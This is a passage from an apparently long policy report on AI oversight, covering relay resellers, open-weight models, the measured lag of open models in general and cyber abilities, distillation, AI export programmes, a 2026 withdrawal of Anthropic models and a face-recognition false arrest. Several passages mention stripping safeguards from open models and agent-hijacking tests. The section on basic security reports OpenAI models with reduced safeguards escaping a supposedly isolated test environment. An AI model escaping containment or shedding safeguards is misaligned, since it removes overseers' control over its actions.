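Governments could pursue the resellers. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that Washington already has the tools to do so. In China, some wholesalers that supply relays have begun to require an internet business registration, which only a real company with at least 1 million yuan in capital can get. Registration would give a cheated customer a company to pursue, but it wouldn't show which model answers a request.

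## Models with open weights

People who download a model's weights can check which model they are running by comparing the file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer published. Because the model runs on their own computers, their prompts don't pass through a relay and the developer can't retire their copies. But nobody outside their organisations can see what they do with the model.

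### What the developer gives up

Developers usually publish weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, describes how people can then train the model further on their own data, which takes far less money and skill than building one. They can also run it on their own machines without sending data to anyone. The developer can no longer see who is using the model, ban them or take the model back. Deleting the web page achieves little, since anyone with a copy can share it. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

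Developers can't recall a model once they have released its weights, and this matters for ordinary faults as well as for misuse. If a developer discovers that its open model mixes up drug names, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't find the clinics that use the old one, let alone make them switch.

A licence can forbid particular uses, but it is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this. It also cites research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they train it on new data, and that standard tests often miss the change. Even a careful council that adapts a model to its own planning documents could make it less safe without noticing.

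Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ran into the recall problem in August 2026. It had trained its GLM-5.3 model to find and exploit security flaws, and it admits in its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability "developed faster than we expected". According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Only selected security partners could use it during that time. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over what people did with the model after the release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, make organisations register before using their models that are best at exploiting flaws. They can require registration for as long as they sell the models, whereas Z.ai could restrict access only until it released the weights.

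### Measuring the open-weight lag

If a closed model scores 70 on a test in January and the first open model to score 70 comes out in June, the open-weight lag is five months. NTIA advised the US government to track this lag because the current abilities of the best closed models are a warning of what open models will do later. The measured lag depends on the choice of test, what counts as a match and the day the measurement stops.

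From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of general ability. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This definition of a match is generous, because Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The lag is six months if the open model must have the higher score outright.

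*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, covers only cyberattacks. Researchers gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. The easiest suited a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest required more than ten years' experience. The researchers also used a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack involves 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the network, it got as far as a closed model from just under seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

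AISI trusts the result from simulated networks less than the one from short tasks, because it has fewer networks than tasks. When a model stalls in a network, it is also hard to tell whether it can't manage the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

The open models were also cheaper. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both solved every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so real costs may differ. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI describes its tests of recent open models as "largely unimpeded" by safeguards.

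In April 2026 AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of problems in five fields and put it about eight months behind the best US models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model six months older in general ability and one four months older in cyber, which agrees with AISI's result on the short tasks.

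The two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* does not give a lag in months. On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models achieved about 20 times.

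The average makes the defence look stronger than it is, since an attacker can run a model ten times and needs only one success. But the simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones, because the model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), which uses a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

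| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best on each day | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
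| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of test explains most of the difference between CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags by eight months and DeepSeek's own estimate of two. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 90 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and Claude scored 60. Developers can tune a model for public tests, deliberately or not, and Epoch suspects that open-model developers do this more. CAISI had also committed to its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick tests DeepSeek did badly on. Its estimate therefore deserves more weight than DeepSeek's.

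The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from two months behind to three in this way. The same effect probably explains much of the difference between the two cyber estimates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between a closed model from March (157) and one from late April (162). That put it six to seven months behind in mid-October. But its weights had been out for about seven weeks by then, so its lag at release was closer to AISI's range. Epoch also warns that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

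The lag also varies by skill. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models are about seven months behind at reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking, and it looks fairly steady at a few months. AISI's cyber estimate fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch's general estimate rose slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. Raschka's figures for the lag at release were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026.

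All these estimates give the age of the closed models that today's open ones can match, but a defender would rather know when an open model will match today's best closed one. AISI says its result doesn't predict this, particularly after the unusually large jump in cyber ability that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Six months later, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with GPT-5.5 on Epoch's cyber index but was still five points below Mythos Preview. By then the best closed models had reached 171 on the index.

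### Twelve months of work with four to seven months' warning

AISI calls the lag a preparation time for defenders. Suppose a hospital needs twelve months to replace its old servers and train its staff, and it starts on the day that a closed model first shows a dangerous new ability. An open model matches that ability four to seven months later. From then on, attackers can use it without the safeguards, and the hospital isn't ready:

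time exposed = time needed to upgrade − open-weight lag

With a lag of seven months, the hospital is exposed for five months, and with a lag of four months, it is exposed for eight. Exposure doesn't mean that anyone will attack or that an attack would work.

The assumed starting date is optimistic. A hospital that spends three months getting its budget approved is exposed for eight to eleven months. The assumption that attackers can't misuse the closed model in the meantime is also doubtful, because of unauthorised relays. Closed models keep improving, so a new countdown may begin before the hospital has finished responding to the last one.

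If the hospital could finish its upgrades in six months, it would be exposed for two months at most. Lengthening the lag by six months would have the same effect, but no single hospital or government controls the lag. Giving defenders early access to the best closed models can also make the warning more useful.

### Why open models keep up

The cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more organisations reach a given level, from a performance effect, which lets each organisation reach a higher level for the same money. In the estimate that Kembery cites, the computing requirement halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, a model that takes $100 million of computing to train today would take about $10 million in 28 months, which many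 more companies could afford. A company that still had $100 million to spend could by then train a model that would cost about $1 billion today. So the richest developers can stay ahead while everyone else gains access to the capabilities those developers had before, which is roughly the pattern in the lag estimates.

Running a model also gets cheaper. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. This matters for oversight because large models usually run in commercial data centres, where, as NTIA notes, a legal request to take one down is more likely to work. A model on a home computer has no hosting company to receive such a request.

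Distillation also helps developers catch up. A developer collects a large number of a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It needs only the answers, which it can get by prompting the stronger model through an ordinary account or a relay, or by buying other people's conversations with it. The account bans and server-side filters that restrict the stronger model's use don't apply to the new model.

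Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

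Sources disagree about how much distillation shortens the lag. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Washington is right, stopping distillation would lengthen the lag and give defenders more time. At least some evidence points to other factors. Z.ai's researchers released their first GLM model in March 2021, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes the company's success mostly to being very good at its work. Costs would also keep falling without distillation.

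### What a recipient can do with the weights

Open weights remove several of the obstacles a recipient faces when it tries to check an AI through an API. The benefits AISI lists include private hosting, which sends no data back to the developer, and a stable model that no supplier can change or withdraw. A hospital could run its test cases once and know that the results still applied a year later, as long as it hadn't changed the model or its settings. It could also hire any auditor without asking the developer's permission.

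CAISI's work shows that an outside auditor can test an open-weight model without its developer's help. To measure the full abilities of the closed US models, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off, which only their developers could provide. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. Its results contradicted DeepSeek's account of its own model. CAISI also found that none of 31 publicly known attacks could hijack GLM-5.2 when it was working as an agent, which would be useful to a firm planning to let it read customers' emails.

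Open weights can also help in an emergency. Hugging Face suffered a breach in 2026 that involved OpenAI's models, and safeguards on the leading US models blocked requests for help investigating it. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. Safeguards can't always distinguish a defender studying an attack from the attacker, and a defender with its own copy of a capable model doesn't need a provider's approval to use it.

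But the weights show only part of how a developer made the model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists the training data and methods specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed. An auditor can test what such a model does but can't search its training data for the source of a fault.

### Who has the skill to use them

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters. CAISI ran a version that stores each parameter in one byte, so the weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than an office computer has. Holding them would take at least six of the H200 chips that CAISI used, which are among the most expensive on the market.

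Then someone has to set the model up correctly. CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that its scores were similar. On the mathematics tests it also used a prompt from Z.ai, without which scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. A city that skipped these steps might blame the model for a fault in its own installation. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied couldn't develop their own AI, and they probably couldn't carry out these steps either.

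A less ambitious recipient can run a smaller model on a single machine. If Epoch's finding still holds, that model would match what the best models could do about a year earlier, which may be enough for summarising council minutes. Someone would still have to install the model, keep the computer secure and check the summaries.

Many users avoid this work by paying a company to host an open model for them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. These customers give up many of the advantages of open weights. Their data goes to the host, and monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues suggests that the model may change without notice.

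The customer still has one advantage over users of a closed model. An auditor can download the weights and generate genuine answers to compare with the host's, without needing the official API. If the host is serving something else, the customer can switch to another host and keep the same model, which is hard to do when only one company sells it.

Universities, large hospitals, state agencies and firms with their own engineers can benefit greatly from open weights. A small town benefits much less unless someone with engineering skills tests the model for it. Since every unmodified copy of a model is identical, one good test can serve many towns, though it can't show whether the model suits a particular town's records.

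### Marginal risk in 2024 and now

Arguments about whether developers should publish weights often turn on marginal risk. NTIA defined this as the risk that open weights add to what already exists, and counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater with open weights than with the same kind of model behind an API.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller models.
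3. It comes from future open models, over and above those that are already available.

The definition matters because people often overlook that restricting a model achieves little if a criminal could have found the same information in a library. In July 2024 NTIA concluded that there wasn't enough evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act, and warned that evidence of a serious risk might appear only after a model's release.

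The evidence has changed since 2024, when NTIA wrote that no model gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 several developers could no longer rule out such help with biological weapons. Users can remove many of the safeguards against it from an open model. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each.

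Attackers can get some access to closed models through relays and stolen accounts, so open weights should be compared with closed models as people actually use them. The added risk of open weights is smaller by that comparison, but it remains because the developer of a closed model can still ban an account or withdraw the model.

The third condition has a weakness when releases come every few months. Each new open model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last and so pass the test, but after ten releases the total increase in danger could be large. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another.

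Some supporters of open models think the added risk is real but manageable. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had happened in the month after its release. The comparison is a bit generous, since the two models are five points apart on Epoch's cyber index. Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October. He largely stands by the argument but says he is nervous about it, and that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker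 would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

The disagreement is largely about whether defenders can adapt as fast as attackers. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can respond. Both could be right about different organisations, since Hugging Face had engineers who could turn GLM-5.2 into a defence during a breach, and few hospitals have such staff. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far.

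## States that import AI

A government can easily download an open model, but a national AI project usually also needs data centres, software and engineers. Many states import all of these, sometimes from a single supplier. They then depend on a foreign company and on the government that regulates it, which can stop the supply for reasons unrelated to the buyer.

### What an importing state receives

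Suppose a country of two million people wants an AI system to help nurses in rural clinics decide which patients to send to hospital. Its health ministry has no AI engineers. A foreign company offers to build a small data centre, supply the model and the nurses' software, and train local staff. The company's home government offers a loan for most of the cost. The ministry would have more control over some parts of this package than others.

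| Part | What the ministry gets | What it controls afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors in a local data centre | The machines, within the terms of the export licence |
| Cloud | Computing on the supplier's machines | Its own data and accounts |
| Model | An API, or a copy of the weights | What it sends to the API, or its own copy |
| Application | The nurses' software | Settings that the supplier allows |
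| Training | Courses for staff | Whatever skills the courses cover |
| Finance | A loan or guarantee | Very little after signing |

A single supplier is convenient because one company has to make the parts work together and the ministry knows whom to call, but it is also harder to leave. If the ministry wants to replace the model, it may have to replace the nurses' software too, while still repaying the loan and without the people who understand the system best, because they work for the supplier.

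### The American AI Exports Program

The United States now promotes packages of this kind. Under Executive Order 14320, the Commerce Department invites consortia of companies to assemble complete American AI systems, which US officials then offer to foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required each consortium to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, models, security, and applications for fields such as healthcare or defence. The call was open from 1 April to 30 June.

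Under the American AI Exports Program, the lead company must be American, and at least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States. Models must usually come from companies with majority American ownership, and no package can include an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. A foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware or models only in its own country, and only as an exception. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin research institute GPPi, gives the example of Mistral, which could supply the model in a package for France.

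The American government can help a chosen consortium sell abroad, though the department does not guarantee any help. Diplomats can introduce the consortium to foreign governments, export officials can move its licence applications up the queue, and the department can refer it to federal lenders. Applicants could also say which kinds of support they wanted, including loans, guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance.

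The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) put the number of applications at 78. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). GPPi cites a Politico report in which former Commerce officials said it was far fewer than expected. Without a published forecast, outsiders can't tell who is right.

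On 16 November the department picked 33 consortia for the programme, which is now called the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the result as a menu for foreign buyers. Only 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 groups. Selection doesn't come with a contract, as *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (Prokerala, 2026) points out. On 30 November a second route opened for companies that already have a particular foreign deal in view, and they need to supply only the layers that the deal requires.

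### No questions about the buyer

In the first round, a consortium didn't have to name a buyer, so the department had no way to judge whether a buyer could oversee the system. Applicants had to describe their privacy and security measures and say who would build, own, operate and support the package. Training for the buyer's staff was optional. The department considered whether each proposal met the programme's rules, advanced the executive order's goals, and was sound on national security and cybersecurity. None of the criteria covered whether a buyer could test the system, see its errors or switch it off.

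The security requirements are useful because they help protect patient records, but a secure model may still recommend discharging a patient who needs surgery.

This silence is defensible, because a foreign government might resent an American examination of its competence and turn to a Chinese supplier that didn't impose one. The department could avoid giving offence by putting the duty on the seller instead, requiring every package to include access for independent auditors, a record of the system's answers and a way to export the buyer's data. This would be easier under the second route, because its applicants have a specific deal and presumably a known buyer.

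Critics also doubt that the programme changes much. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft and not just to approve deals that companies would make anyway. By only approving such deals, the government would spread little extra AI and miss a chance to improve their terms. GPPi raises a possibility that is more worrying for buyers, that Washington could make access to restricted technology depend on buying American at every layer. A state would then have fewer suppliers to turn to if something went wrong.

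### What American officials do check

Other US controls do require close checks on the buyer, mainly to keep advanced chips away from China. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement of 23 November that allows the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The deal sets conditions on who can enter the buildings, who can use the chips remotely and how operators check their customers' identities. The US Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

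These checks may well detect a Chinese company renting computing power through an intermediary, but they won't show whether a Qatari hospital's software handles the local dialect correctly.

A new rule may also affect who runs the data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the agency sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian company building a data centre in Kuala Lumpur would therefore need a licence, while an American company building one there generally wouldn't. The rule has a clear security purpose, but it gives these five countries a reason to let American companies own the machines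 that run their AI.

### Chinese infrastructure and Chinese weights

China exports AI partly through the Digital Silk Road, a state-backed initiative that supplies digital technology and infrastructure to other countries. *An Open Door*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the appeal to poorer countries, which can find Western systems expensive and slow to deploy. It also lists drawbacks, including dependence on Chinese systems and workers and possible surveillance. China has backed these exports with diplomacy. In 2024 it co-sponsored an international plan to help countries build their AI abilities, and it leads the new World AI Cooperation Organization.

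Chinese infrastructure projects are hard to oversee for much the same reason as American packages, because most of the ministry's staff don't know how the supplier's system works, though its engineers do. Digital Silk Road projects involve many separate contracts, so outsiders find it hard to tell whether any contract requires that the buyer be able to test the system.

Chinese developers also publish open-weight models, which a government can download without a deal with Beijing. Its copy will keep working if relations worsen, and the government can test the model more freely than either country's packaged systems are likely to allow. But the download needs no approval, so nobody checks whether the government can oversee the model.

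A state can also run a Chinese model on American chips, but that may become politically awkward. The US programme excludes Chinese models, and GPPi expects Washington to persuade or coerce other countries into avoiding Chinese technology, as it did with mixed results for 5G phone networks.

### Which governments import face recognition

The best-known quantitative evidence on AI exports concerns surveillance. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) uses records of 1,636 AI export deals involving 136 importing countries to compare what countries with different political systems bought, from whom and when. Chinese companies accounted for 250 of the deals and American companies for 215. China's lead was larger in face recognition, with 201 deals to America's 128.

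Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China. The same pattern did not appear for other advanced technologies from China or for AI from the United States, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect how much these governments buy from China. They were also especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, and the imports coincided with a decline in the quality of their institutions.

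The timing suggests that governments buy face recognition to control protest, but it doesn't prove that the cameras weakened the institutions. A government frightened by demonstrations might buy cameras and pressure judges in the same year. Counting deals also gives a small trial in one city the same weight as a national network, and researchers can count only the deals that become public. The pattern could partly reflect which customers American companies turn away. The deals also predate today's general-purpose models, so they provide little evidence of who is importing those models.

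These findings complicate the idea that importing states need more capacity to audit AI. A security ministry that wants to identify protesters would benefit from a careful accuracy test, because more accurate cameras would find more of them. Its citizens need courts, journalists or a parliament that can examine the ministry. Such states are more like malicious users than like a health ministry that wants to check its software but can't.

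### Decisions made in procurement offices

*Small States, Big Signals* (2026), a report by the United Nations Development Programme, examines how AI reaches the public sector in small states. It draws on workshops, meetings with officials and others, and visits in eleven countries and territories. Its main finding is that many of the most important decisions about AI are made in procurement offices, vendor contracts and software updates, or informally by civil servants who have no clear guidance. A national AI strategy may have little effect on these decisions.

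The finding closely resembles what Johnson and colleagues heard in American cities and what the New South Wales auditor found in councils, which is some evidence that it isn't peculiar to poor countries. But people who join a UN programme on AI safety have probably thought about the subject more than most officials, and workshops can't show how often contracts fail to protect the buyer.

In Trinidad and Tobago, participants saw purchasing as a way to govern AI without waiting for a law. A ministry can write its expectations into its next purchase contract, while legislation could take years. According to UNDP, officials there are starting to use procurement to ask vendors harder questions before a system becomes embedded in government work. The country has a Ministry of Public Administration and Artificial Intelligence and is preparing a national framework, but several institutions share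 responsibility for oversight and have to coordinate.

This approach costs little, but it works only if the vendor wants the sale enough to accept the terms. Trinidad and Tobago has about 1.5 million people, and a cloud company could do without its business. The American city employees who asked vendors for error rates and got no answer had the same problem, even though their market is much larger. Small states might do better if they agreed on common contract terms and refused to buy without them.

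They also have few people to enforce the terms. GovInsider's *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, an opinion piece about small island states, says their data protection authorities have one to five technical staff, compared with hundreds in Europe. It describes a minister who must choose between a foreign company's secret cyclone-prediction model and no early warning at all. Most ministers would take the model, and would probably be right to. They could still check its forecasts against the storms that arrive, even without access to the model.

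### Few states can test a frontier model

Checking a cyclone forecast is far easier than finding out whether a frontier model, one of the most capable in the world, could help someone attack a power grid. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2025. In a preliminary report published in July 2026, the panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. Computing power, evaluation skills and data are concentrated where companies build AI, so most UN member states depend on systems they can't build, inspect or audit.

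The United States controls about three quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent, according to the panel's figures as reported by The Next Web (2026). A state can test a model without a supercomputer, but it needs some computing power, people who can design the tests and, for a closed model, the developer's cooperation.

The panel's finding is a judgment by about forty experts, and counting the governments that have a working test laboratory would make it more precise. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticises the panel for presenting a smooth consensus and noting only that "no member endorses every point", so readers can't tell whether any members disagreed with this finding. The finding still seems unlikely to be far wrong, given how much trouble Ontario had testing AI scribes, which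 are much simpler.

### The World Bank's case for adoption

Even if most states can't assess the most capable AI, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives them strong reasons to start using AI before they can. Progress in developing countries is at its slowest in 75 years, and the Bank thinks AI could bring about in a decade progress that might otherwise take a century. AI can provide expertise these countries lack. A clinic without a radiologist can use software to screen X-rays, and farmers who rarely see an adviser can get better weather forecasts.

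It also warns that AI could leave much of the developing world behind, as earlier technological revolutions did. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. AI is arriving much sooner. Middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

In the example of the nurses, suppose that without AI they wrongly send home 10 of every 100 patients who need a hospital, and that with it they send home 6. If a ministry delays the system for two years to build a testing team, four more of every 100 go without care during the delay. But an untested system could instead raise the number to 15, and the ministry wouldn't know which had happened. It could find out by running a trial in a few clinics, which would do much less harm than a national delay.

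The World Bank's own evidence supports trials of this kind. The Bank reports that few health uses of AI have been evaluated well enough to justify large-scale deployment. Only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in healthcare measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of their care. The report also describes shortcomings in an attempt in Bangladesh to use mobile phone data to identify poor people who needed assistance. The benefits of adoption may be large, but for many systems nobody has measured them.

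The Bank advises countries to adopt existing AI tools first, then adapt them to local languages, institutions and data, and only much later, if ever, build frontier models. A tool trained in rich countries may give advice that doesn't fit local conditions, and a farmer who can't read needs answers by voice on a basic phone. The Bank also advises governments to use their buying power to test AI before they expand its use, and to make sure their systems work with several suppliers so that they depend less on any one.

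### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models, versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, to any foreign person, whether inside the United States or abroad. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

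Anthropic withdrew the models on 12 June and restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A health ministry whose software used one of them would have had to use a weaker model, if it had one ready, or paper forms for those 19 days. The ministry could not have prevented this by testing the model thoroughly or choosing a more responsible developer, because a government with which it had no contract could stop the system.

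The US government apparently acted because the models could find and exploit security flaws. An emergency stop can also benefit importing states by keeping that ability from criminals. But allied governments had reason to object that they got no notice and had no say in how the United States used the stop.

The interruption was short and covered only two models, and nobody seems to have measured the harm it caused. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign customers from Americans, so the order disrupted American businesses too, which probably added to the pressure to lift it. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future government could cut off only foreign customers and face much less opposition at home.

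### What a state can do for itself

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that most states can't secure that access by building their own models. The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If a state budgeted for today's best model and took three years to build a competitor, the cost of competing would by then have grown by a factor of 8 to 43. Computing costs are falling fast enough that a middle-sized country could hope to train a model that would have been good three years earlier, but it couldn't expect to keep up with the leaders.

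Hardly anyone can control how a model is trained, but Woodward and Rogoyski think a state can control where it runs, what data it can access, how people use it and who is responsible for it. The table shows how each of the six measures they propose would have helped a state in June 2026.

| Measure | How it would have helped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantees of access | Continued access, or at least notice | The other government can break its promise |
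| Running models on machines the state controls | Services on those models continue | Needs chips and engineers |
| Open-weight models as a fallback | A replacement that nobody can withdraw | Less capable, and politically exposed |
| Sharing capability with neighbours | Lower cost for the other measures | Partners have to agree |
| Developing talent | Staff who can switch models quickly | They may leave for better pay |
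| Basic cyber security | Less reliance on frontier AI for defence | Doesn't keep other services running |

A guarantee would deal most directly with the June problem, but a small state has little to offer the United States in return. It can arrange an open-weight fallback alone. Woodward and Rogoyski find that open models are more capable than people commonly assume, but also more exposed to politics, since many of the best come from China. Over the longer term, a state can keep the copies it has but can't count on developers to keep publishing better ones. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models with open weights has fallen steadily since 2020.

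The health ministry also needs to practise using its fallback, the open model. It could run several hundred past cases with known outcomes through both its usual model and the open one. It would then know how many more mistakes to expect after a switch, and could tell nurses which kinds of patient to refer without relying on the software. Repeating the exercise after each update would also test the main supplier's model.

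Basic security may help most states more in the near term than access to any particular model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the danger of losing access to frontier AI as a future one, because most successful break-ins still exploit ordinary failings such as unpatched software and default passwords. They also think much of the near-term risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain AI. Their example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards, got out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated. A health ministry that can't make its imported model more reliable can still withhold the password to the national patient register from it.

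## Whether weaker oversight leads to more harm

Weak oversight leads to harm only if something goes wrong that a check would have caught. A health ministry that can't test its imported model may still have a good one, in which case the lack of testing does no harm. But a system can make an error that nobody notices, someone can misuse a system unchecked, or attackers can use AI against an organisation with weak defences. The evidence is best for errors, because some have put innocent people in jail, and those people's lawyers have reconstructed what happened.

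### How a false match becomes an arrest

In November 2023 a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Nine months later police arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lives more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the town. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on Dillon's behalf, describes the investigation. It gives only his side, though it quotes police records for some of the main points:

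1. An officer photographed a computer screen that was showing the restaurant's security footage. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned to one side.
2. The investigating officer sent pictures to nearby forces. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face recognition search and reported "a 93% match" with Dillon. He allegedly didn't mention the poor image or how many other faces the search had returned.
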